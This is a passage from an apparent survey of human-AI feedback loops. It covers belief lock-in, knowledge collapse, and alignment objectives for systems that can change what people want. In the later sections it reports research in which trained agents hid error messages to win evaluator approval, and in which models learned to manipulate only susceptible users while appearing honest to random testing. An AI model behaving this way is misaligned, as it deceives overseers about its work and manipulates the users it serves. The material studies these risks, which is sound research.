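Language models can also treat repeated evidence as new evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on reports that either introduced a new observation or relayed an old one. With ordinary training, relaying the same evidence eight times shifted the models' log-odds by about 1, enough to raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.73. A training method that penalized such shifts reduced them by about 90%, and the models still responded to new evidence. However, the prompts stated where each report came from, which ordinary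 web pages often don't.

### The condition for lock-in

In Qiu and colleagues' model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. They keep taking noisy measurements of it, and they combine these with what they hear. The people hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from all of them. The AI counts each person's evidence at a fraction λ₁ of face value, and each person counts the AI's at a fraction λ₂:

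AI's evidence = its own measurements + λ₁ × (sum of all people's evidence)

person's evidence = their own measurements + λ₂ × (AI's evidence)

Each trip around the loop multiplies the evidence already in it by

g = (N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if g is at most 1 and never does if g is greater than 1. For the two residents above, g is 2. All 15 simulation runs with g = 1.1 settled on a wrong value. With 100 people, lock-in occurs even if λ₁ and λ₂ are only slightly above 0.1.

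New evidence doesn't correct the error, even though everyone in the model takes a measurement at every step. Each step adds the same amount of new evidence, while the echo of old evidence grows exponentially, so the earliest measurements dominate. If everyone takes one measurement per trip around the loop and the AI takes none, the first round ends up with a share 1 − 1/g of the total weight, which is half when g = 2 and three quarters when g = 4.

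However, "false" in this theorem means not exactly right. Under the same simplification, the final estimate with g = 2 is about as accurate as the average of three rounds of measurements. If 100 people make independent errors of about 10 minutes each, their locked-in estimate will typically be off by only 0.6 minutes, though they will be far too sure of it. A large error requires a mistake that people share at the start, such as one caused by a misleading early news report. If everyone's first measurement is 10 minutes too high and later ones are right on average, the final estimate stays 5 minutes too high, however much evidence follows.

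The condition also depends on the AI adding up everyone's evidence, which would make g enormous with a million users even if trust were low. If the AI instead averaged its users' evidence, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and g would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to give the AI's evidence more than full weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to discount opinions more as the group grows. Real chatbots also answer in words, and once an answer describes something as certain, the next one can't express a thousand times more evidence.

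### Simulated people and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop using the language model GPT-4.1-Nano to play both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four issues, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the authority summarized everyone's opinions, and the people read the summary and updated their opinions. On each issue, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one issue, the average started near 0.5 and ended near 0.9.

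This drift to the extremes probably reflects something about GPT-4.1-Nano, perhaps a leaning it already had on these issues. Double counting doesn't explain it. In the formal model, the final belief is a weighted average of people's evidence, so a balanced group should normally end near the middle. The simulated people received no new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether such evidence would have stopped the drift.

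Qiu and colleagues took their data on real users from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. Their measure of diversity is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in this tree. The main analysis covers concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

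Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. A stronger test is whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version of a model, because most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data. Results on other measures were mostly consistent with this for two of the switches but mixed for the third. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

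Even a clear drop would not show that the loop caused it, because a new version may differ from the old one in its abilities, tone and refusals, any of which could change what people use it for.

A fall in topic diversity is also different from a fall in belief diversity. People with different opinions about abortion may all mention the same concepts, and people who agree about everything may still ask about different subjects. Less diversity isn't always harmful either, since beliefs also converge when people learn the truth. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a paper on how language models narrow the range of topics, likewise doesn't treat similar outputs as a problem in themselves. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments.

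### A small bias passed through an AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment that ran one turn of the loop. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 judgements classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

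Another 50 people then did the same task, but saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. Before seeing any of the classifier's answers, they had judged 50% of arrays to be more sad. By the last of six blocks, their initial answers were "more sad" 61% of the time, about three quarters of the way to the classifier's rate.

The classifier amplified the bias because people's judgements were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias toward "more sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every array as more sad, because if the faces give no clue to the label, the best guess is always the more common label. The first group's share of "more sad" answers had also fallen from 57% in its first block to 52% later, so the classifier preserved and enlarged an error that people were correcting.

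Replacing the classifier with people stopped the amplification. A second group, who saw the first group's answers, chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and a third group who saw the second group's answers didn't become measurably more biased. Part of the AI's influence came from its being labelled an AI. The rate in the last block reached only 55% when the researchers presented the classifier's answers as another person's, and it was the same when they presented human answers as an AI's.

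An accurate AI can improve people's judgement in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points shifted their own estimates by 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally strong.

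A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which portrayed financial managers as white men in 85% of its images. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces. They chose a white man 32% of the time before briefly viewing the generated images and 38% of the time afterward. A control group that saw fractals instead showed no significant change.

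Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second AI on the judgements of people whom the first had biased, so they didn't test whether the bias keeps growing. They also didn't test how long the bias lasts. Quick judgements about faces and dots are probably easier to shift than long-held beliefs.

### When a shared source helps

Even a model that learns only from people can make them more accurate if it combines their knowledge better than they do by talking to each other. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study when this happens by adding an AI to DeGroot's averaging model. Each person starts with one independent estimate of an unknown number, and no further evidence arrives. The AI's output a(t) then changes as

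a(t+1) = u a(t) + (1 − u) M(t)

where M(t) is a weighted average of people's current beliefs and u is the share of its old output that the AI keeps. Each person gives weight b to the AI and 1 − b to the people they listen to. Everyone eventually agrees, so the question is whether the consensus gives each person's starting estimate its proper weight.

Suppose two thirds of a city's residents live in the north and one third in the south, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone from their own side as to someone from the other. All starting estimates are equally reliable, so the northern estimates should have a combined weight of 0.67. Without an AI, their weight is 0.76, because segregation gives the larger group extra influence. The next table uses the paper's formula to show their weight with an AI.

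| Training data and reliance on the AI | Fast updating (u = 0.1) | Slow updating (u = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Data in proportion to population, b = 0.2 for everyone | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Same data, b = 0.05 in the north and 0.8 in the south | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 90% of data from the north, b = 0.2 for everyone | 0.81 | 0.89 |

A slow AI keeps a record of what people thought before they influenced one another, and its output gradually draws everyone toward that record. If the record represents the population fairly, the consensus is close to ideal. A fast AI keeps relearning beliefs that the network and the AI itself have already distorted. In the second row, the southerners replace most of their own discussion with the AI's answers, so their knowledge has less influence and the fast AI makes the consensus worse than it would be without any AI.

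Developers rarely know how segregated their users are or how much each group relies on the model. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues therefore look for training weights that would improve the consensus across a range of these conditions. They prove that essentially no such weights exist unless u is above a certain value. Even slow updating can't make up for badly unbalanced data, as the last row shows. Giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably help either. When reliance on the AI is low, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation.

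They also find that separate AIs for separate topics improve on having no AI, even with fast updating. In this version, each AI learns only from the group with first-hand information about its topic, and that group relies on it most. This assumes that someone has already identified the experts, which is often difficult.

People can also protect themselves by checking what they copy. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and others simulated Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off because copied knowledge goes out of date. The paradox remained when they added an AI that tracked the population's average, but it disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after copying had failed.

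### Advice that replaces learning

A cheap and useful source may also reduce how much people learn for themselves. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulates people who can either sample the full range of knowledge or pay less for an AI that mostly covers its centre. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the 100 most recent samples. If many people choose the AI, rare ideas disappear from this estimate, and later generations may not realize these ideas are worth looking for.

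Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale where 0 means that the two distributions are identical and 1 means that they don't overlap. Peterson reports that the gap after nine generations is 0.09 if the AI costs as much as learning directly, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is 50% cheaper. These figures depend on the assumption that the AI neglects rare ideas. People in the model can prevent public knowledge from collapsing if they recognize the value of those ideas and pay to find them.

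In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) show that even accurate advice could have this effect. In their model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. When people study their own case, they also add a little to general knowledge, which benefits everyone else. An AI that supplies the specific knowledge improves their decisions today but gives them less reason to study.

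Let X be the precision of general knowledge, L the precision that people's learning adds in one period and D the rate at which the world changes. Then

1/X(t+1) = 1/[X(t) + L(t)] + D

When general knowledge X is small, keeping it constant takes an L of about DX². But people also have less reason to study when X is small, because specific knowledge is then harder to use. The reward for effort is proportional to √X, so if a 1% fall in reward reduces effort by η%, effort is proportional to X^(η/2). If η is above 4, effort falls faster than X² as X shrinks, so below some level of X, people learn too little to maintain general knowledge and it shrinks toward zero. A more accurate AI raises that level, and past a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses from any starting point.

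An elasticity of 4 is a demanding condition, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar didn't measure it. They cite evidence that activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell as people turned to AI. That evidence shows that AI can replace public contributions, but it doesn't establish whether the elasticity, η, is 0.5 or 5.

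The critique also questions the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. In an extension where AI creates some, knowledge falls to a positive level instead of zero. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people can't pass on what they know.

The two papers with Acemoglu as an author reach different conclusions about shared sources because they study different kinds of sources. In the knowledge-collapse model, better pooling of what people have learned always helps, but better personal advice can eventually do harm. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, summarizes the paper's policy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes deliberately imprecise AI as politically and competitively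 infeasible.

### Several models and filtered data

Most of these models contain a single AI, but real users can choose among several. In the lock-in model, competition helps only if the AIs learn from different people. If ten AIs each learn from a separate tenth of the population, g falls to a tenth of its value. If all ten learn from everyone and people divide their trust among them, g stays the same. If people treat agreement among the ten as independent confirmation and trust each one fully, g is ten times as large.

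Developers also filter training data. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) lists curating data and mixing human text with synthetic text among the proposed remedies for model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on model-generated text. But removing machine-written text doesn't remove ideas that people got from a machine. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article themselves. A detector would correctly classify the article as human, although its list came from the model. Writers who all rely on the same top search results can also narrow the range of ideas, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

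Repeated training may also amplify a model's traits less than the lock-in argument suggests. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) studies how traits pass from one model's output into the next model's training, and its title indicates that repeating the process mostly adds little. This is evidence against runaway growth within the models, but it doesn't test the path through people, who account for half of the double counting in Qiu and colleagues' model.

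## Alignment when the system can change what people believe

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people want. Developers usually represent what someone wants as a single reward function and train the system to maximise it, assuming the function stays the same. But a feed or a chatbot can change what that person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

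### A reward function for every state of mind

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward R(s, a, s′) when action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ, which includes beliefs, preferences, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate the system's actions. In the resulting dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, an action can change both the world and the person:

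T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = probability that action a leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The same meal can therefore have a low reward under the function Alice has when she asks for help and a high reward under the one she has when she eats it.

A developer who treats θ as part of the world's state and keeps a single reward function must still choose which Alice judges the meal, because the formalism doesn't determine this. The obvious rule uses her opinion at the time, but other rules are possible. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process can represent whichever rule the developer picks, provided that each state records the whole history.

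When one policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, nobody has to choose which state to judge policies by. Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. His rewards are:

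| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's total reward, with each step's reward as Bob judges it at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories for H steps yields −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing yields 10H. Over two steps, showing them yields 0 and doing nothing yields 20, so the system does nothing. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. For any period of three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to convert Bob at once and keep him converted.

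This objective adds up rewards from different times, which assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers dispute this assumption. A defender of the objective could say that −100 is too high, because original Bob would have given conversion a lower reward if it were really so bad. He would have to put it below −8,900 to protect himself over 100 steps, but converted Bob could then raise his own numbers in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

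Carroll and colleagues judge whether the system influenced Bob by comparing his cognitive states with a baseline, which is how those states would have evolved if the system had done nothing. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under that objective makes his states depart from the baseline. This includes side effects, so a system can have such an incentive even if its reward doesn't depend on Bob's mind. The definition also requires specifying what it means for the system to do nothing, which is hard for a news feed that has to show something.

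### Longer and shorter horizons

Shortening the system's planning horizon, as Bob's case suggests, can prevent some kinds of influence but encourage others. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time to recover an initial loss such as Bob's −100. It also leaves later harms out of the system's planning. Clickbait raises engagement now but erodes trust in the site, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, apparently with success. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to make viewing addictive.

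Whether the same influence is worthwhile can depend on the number of steps considered. In one of their constructed examples, the system can't influence the person within a single step. Over two to five steps it can, but it loses reward by doing so. Influence becomes the best policy over six to fifteen steps and stops being the best at sixteen, because the reward it brings shrinks at every step.

They also prove a result for deterministic processes in which a person can change once and never change back. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises rewards as the person judges them at the time will cause the change whenever its horizon is long enough. This holds however much reward is lost in bringing about the change, since a long enough future makes up for any fixed loss.

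### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight ways to decide whose judgement counts, testing them on Bob and several other examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate it. The table shows what each objective recommends for Bob (who starts out unconverted), for Derek, and for a site that can offer news or clickbait and plans only one or two steps ahead.

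| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | News site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each step | convert | leave alone | news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | the person at the end | convert | push towards poetry | news |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | leave alone | push towards poetry | clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | the person as they would have become without the system | leave alone | push towards poetry | clickbait |
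| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each step, but the system may not alter the baseline evolution | leave alone | leave alone | news |
| Myopic reward | the person now, about the next step only | leave alone | push towards poetry | clickbait |
| Privileged reward | one cognitive state that the developer picks | depends on the state | depends on the state | depends on the state |
| ParetoUD | every cognitive state the person could reach | leave alone | leave alone | news |

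Recommenders trained for long-term engagement come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state when they click. Final reward gives the system even more freedom. A single step of conspiracy theories converts Bob, who then scores that step +100. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. They suggest that sycophancy may arise this way.

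Judging the system by the user's initial preferences gives it no incentive to change the judge, but it can still harm the user. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers by chance. It will also push Derek to become a poet, a life he will hate, because he approves of it beforehand. Carroll and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a therapy chatbot learns the wishes of a user who endorses unhealthy thought patterns, then keeps encouraging those patterns after he might have begun to question them.

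The natural shifts objective avoids some of this lock-in, because people change even without the system. But under this objective the system gets no credit for helping someone change for the better, and the objective still fails in Derek's case. The penalised score for recommenders in the earlier section on long-term engagement combines this objective with the initial and real-time ones.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, first discards every policy that any reachable cognitive state would rate below doing nothing. From the rest, it picks a policy for which any alternative that one cognitive state rates higher is rated lower by another. For Bob, only inaction remains, because the original Bob prefers it to everything else. Carroll and colleagues accept that this will often happen, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

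### The aggregator's reader under the same objectives

The news reader from the earlier sections illustrates how these objectives behave when θ is an opinion that follows an update rule. This illustration is not from Carroll and colleagues. The reader's anchor is +0.30, and her anchor and content weights are both 0.15. Her reward for an article is her probability of clicking on it, and the random feed represents doing nothing.

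| Objective | Feed it selects | Long-run opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time or final reward | always +1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Initial, natural shifts or myopic reward | always +1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Constrained real-time reward | random | 0.15 on average | 0.50 |

Judging every article by her initial opinion selects the same feed as rewarding her clicks in real time. A reader who stayed at 0.30 would click on 65% of +1 articles and 35% of −1 articles, so the system shows her only +1 articles. This objective doesn't reward changing her opinion, but the system changes it as much as one that is rewarded for doing so. Judging articles by the opinion she would have had under the random feed, 0.15, leads to the same choice because 0.15 is also above zero. The feed also depends on when the developer records her initial opinion. If the developer had recorded it after an unlucky start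 had taken her to −0.30, the system would show her −1 articles forever and hold her at −0.35.

The constrained objective prevents the shift. But every article moves her opinion by a predictable amount, so the aggregator can reproduce the baseline exactly only by choosing articles at random, which makes it useless.

ParetoUD allows only policies that score at least as well as the random feed under every opinion she could reach. Those opinions include both positive ones, which favour +1 articles, and negative ones, which favour −1 articles, so an allowed policy must show equal numbers of each kind on average. One such policy tosses a coin on the first day and shows her articles from the winning side for the rest of her life. Its expected score is 0.50 under any fixed opinion, the same as the random feed's, so ParetoUD allows it. Yet the policy moves her opinion to either 0.65 or −0.35, with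 an average click rate of 0.75, because ParetoUD protects her expected reward under each opinion but doesn't limit how far the system changes her.

### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

Carroll and colleagues put beliefs and preferences into the same θ because existing methods for learning rewards can't separate them. They think a change of belief shouldn't normally count as a change in what someone wants. The distinction matters because a belief can be true or false.

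Suppose an assistant can book the resident a trip on the bus. She values the trip at +10 if the new lane has made the bus faster than driving and at −10 if it hasn't. She thinks the probability that the bus is faster is 0.2, so she rates the booking at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. The assistant shows her several surveys that raise her probability to 0.8, and she now rates the booking at +6. The assistant has corrected an error if the surveys are real, and deceived her if it invented them. Her ratings change from −6 to +6 in both cases, so a DR-MDP that contains only the ratings represents the two cases identically.

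Separating belief from preference solves the problem in this example. The user's preferences, +10 for a faster trip and −10 for a slower one, never changed. An objective that used the true travel time instead of her belief, an option Carroll and colleagues mention, would reward the booking if the bus is faster and penalise it if it isn't, so the assistant would gain nothing by misleading her. But someone would have to establish the truth, which is easier for travel times than for most things people ask chatbots about. This objective would also allow an assistant to override a person who is wrong without first trying to convince her.

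Preferences have no true value that could replace the person's own. Carroll and colleagues make this point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while she is tired but does want once she has started. They give this example the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but no rule based only on the numbers can allow one and forbid the other. Carroll and colleagues agree that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that developers could put everything relevant into the rewards for a system that deals with all of people's lives.

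### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Training from human feedback depends on what evaluators believe the system did. In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this problem without the usual assumption that evaluators see everything. In their model, people rate a system according to what they infer from partial observations.

Suppose an AI agent installs software and succeeds 60% of the time, and its evaluators see only a log. If the log shows every error, they approve 60% of the runs. If the agent suppresses error messages, every log looks clean and they approve every run. Training on approval then teaches the agent to suppress error messages, even though no more installations succeed. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the system makes its performance look better than it is.

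If the evaluators know that the agent may hide errors, they will treat a clean log as only 60% likely to mean success, so hiding errors no longer helps. But the agent can now gain by producing a long report that proves each success, even if users would rather it had spent the time on something else. This is overjustification, in which a system gives up too much to make a good impression. Throughout, the evaluators want a working installation, and the agent changes their belief about whether they got one.

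A developer who knows exactly what the evaluators saw, and what they concluded from it, can sometimes work backwards from their ratings to what they value. But Lang and colleagues show that if two outcomes always produce the same log, the developer cannot learn from any number of ratings which one the evaluators would prefer. Lang later developed the idea of explicitly modelling evaluators' beliefs about a system's behaviour and using that model to interpret their feedback. This approach requires a belief model that is correct, or at least flexible enough to include the correct one. Such a model may be hardest to get right for the most capable systems, whose work people are least able to check.

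### Training for user approval

Chatbot users are evaluators too, and a company could train directly on their approval. Marcus Williams and colleagues, including Carroll, tested this in 2024 with users simulated by language models. Models trained to win approval learned manipulative and deceptive tactics in some settings. When only a small minority of users responded well to such tactics, the models could learn to identify those users and behave normally with everyone else.

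Manipulating only susceptible users can raise a model's approval rate even when manipulating everyone would lower it. Suppose 2% of users approve of 90% of manipulative replies and 50% of honest ones, while the rest approve of 10% of manipulative replies and 70% of honest ones. Honest replies to everyone would get 69.6% approval, and manipulative replies to everyone would get 11.6% (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116). A model that manipulates only the 2% would get 70.4%. That gain over honest replies is small, but the reward doesn't penalize the manipulation, and a tester who sampled conversations at random would find honest replies 98% of the time.

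Williams and colleagues also tried remedies such as adding ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler forms of the same behaviour. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but doesn't measure how often real users would reward it.

### Asking people how they want to change

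Since the numbers for Bob and Diana are identical, a system needs other information to treat them differently. One candidate is which preferences people want to have. Diana may well want to become a person who exercises, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* gives the example of a guilty pleasure, a film that someone enjoys while wishing they didn't. People may also care about how their preferences change. Someone might be glad to develop a taste for opera by learning about it, but not because a feed quietly kept showing it to them.

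The paper suggests that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them reject those inferences. Both ideas need forecasts of preference change, and the earlier section on recommenders showed that these are not yet reliable.

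Requiring consent also leaves open whether it should come from Bob before or after his conversion. If the system asks him before every step, he refuses until he is converted and agrees afterward, which is how the myopic objective treats him. A wish about one's own future should be harder to change than a momentary preference, and the paper cites work suggesting that it is. But the paper also acknowledges that a recommender could try to change these wishes first, then get consent for everything else.

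### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should set limits on that influence. They represent beliefs and preferences separately. They also distinguish what the system does from how its designers let it present things, which helps to show who is responsible for a change. The system then tries to improve the person's wellbeing, which it can only estimate, within five constraints:

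| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | the system doesn't cause too much conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values |
| Reflective endorsement | the person doesn't regret the outcome too much afterwards |
| Bounded influence | preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline and don't change too fast |
| Epistemic integrity | factual errors that affect preferences don't grow |
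| Empowerment under uncertainty | the less certain the system is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open |

Converted Bob would easily satisfy two of these constraints, because he has no regrets and a committed conspiracy theorist may feel little inner conflict. Epistemic integrity is the constraint most likely to protect him, since it concerns whether the theories are true. It can't help with Diana, whose case may involve no factual error.

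Bounded influence applies to both of them, but it limits the size of a change regardless of whether the change is welcome. For the aggregator's reader, a limit of 0.15 on the distance from the random feed's average would let her stay at her anchor of 0.30, with a click rate of 0.545. That is a more useful compromise than the random feed. However, the formula can miss influence because it compares average preferences under the two policies. The coin toss takes her to 0.65 or −0.35, which average 0.15, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Averaging the distance of each possible outcome from the baseline would fix this.

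Kanwal and Tran's budget for influence also adds up the distance at every step. A shift of 0.1 that lasts 100 steps uses as much of the budget as a shift of 1 that lasts ten, so a lesson remembered for years could use more of it than a brief, drastic manipulation. They acknowledge that the baseline must vary with the setting, and suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence.

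Whether a chatbot satisfies epistemic integrity depends on how error is measured. The truthful sycophant from the earlier section chooses between two true reports and always confirms the user's view if it can. If error is the square of the user's probability for the false view (the Brier score), the expected error doesn't rise until the user gives that view a probability of about 0.78. With a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the limit is about 0.63. Under either score, the constraint lets the chatbot begin this strategy with an undecided user. The Brier score can also count against impartial reporting. If a user gives the false view a probability of only 0.05, one impartial report raises the expected error slightly, because the harm from a misleading report outweighs the small gain from a correct one. Under a logarithmic score, impartial evidence never raises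 the expected error, provided that the user updates by Bayes' rule and knows how reliable the evidence is.

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its first test. It does, but the second test rejects inaction if another policy is better for one cognitive state and no worse for the rest. Their own framework avoids the bias towards inaction by setting tolerances, but doesn't say what those should be. They present it as a sketch and haven't tested it on people.

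### Assistants that hold people to their past

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine the opposite danger, that a faithful assistant prevents people from changing when they should. Each simulated user has values V, the assistant has a model M of those values, and E is the set of values that works best in the user's society. Leaving out random variation and the influence of other people, their equations are

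V(t+1) = V(t) + k [M(t) − V(t)] + w [E(t) − V(t)]

M(t+1) = M(t) + ℓ [V(t) − M(t)]

The user learns from society at rate w. The assistant updates its model of the user at rate ℓ and pulls the user towards that model with strength k. Because the model lags behind the user's beliefs, this pull slows changes in those beliefs.

If E moves steadily at speed v, the user ends up behind it by v(k + ℓ)/(ℓw). With a speed of 0.002 and a learning rate w of 0.05, the defaults in the simulations, this gives:

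| Assistant's pull (k) | Assistant's learning rate (ℓ) | Distance behind E | Steps for the gap to halve after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 28 |

The last column is calculated from the equations and applies after the first few steps of recovery. An assistant that learns quickly does much less harm because its picture of the user is less out of date.

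Users in this model have little reason to notice the problem. They rely on the assistant according to how closely its values match their own, and the distance between the two sets of values is v/ℓ regardless of how strong the pull is. With the default settings, users rely on the assistant more than 99% of the time while both they and the assistant fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and add that sycophancy would hide the mismatch and make the trap harder to escape. They also describe value lock-in after a large sudden change. In these equations, however, every user eventually reaches E if it stays still after the change, so the lock-in is temporary, though it may last a long time.

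The model also lets society adapt to its members. If institutions move towards people's average values at a rate of 0.05 and the other settings stay at their defaults, norms change a third as fast as they would from outside events alone, compared with half as fast without the assistants' pull.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that in the basic model, any pull from the assistant makes users worse off when norms drift steadily. This follows almost directly from their assumptions, because the assistant knows only the user's past and nothing about E, so it can't give useful advice about a changing world. Their "alignment strength" is the assistant's influence on the user, so the result doesn't show that an assistant does harm by faithfully serving people's wishes if it leaves their values alone.

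They connect the result with the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should give weight to their past, present and future selves. An assistant that learns only from the past gives future selves no weight. But someone still has to set the weights. If Bob's original and converted selves count equally, showing him conspiracy theories scores 0 per step and doing nothing scores −45, so the system should convert him. Preventing this requires giving his original self about 65% of the weight.

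Tomašev and colleagues suggest adaptive alignment, in which the assistant weakens its pull when the user is far from E and restores it once they have caught up. In the simulations, this works best if the assistant also learns faster during the change, because otherwise the restored pull draws the user back toward the assistant's outdated model. All of this requires knowing E. Traffic counts could supply E for the resident's belief about the bus lane, but for her opinion of the lane, E would be whatever view fits best with the society around her. An assistant designed to help people reach that view would treat a justified dissenter as someone who had fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity, but their model cannot represent this.
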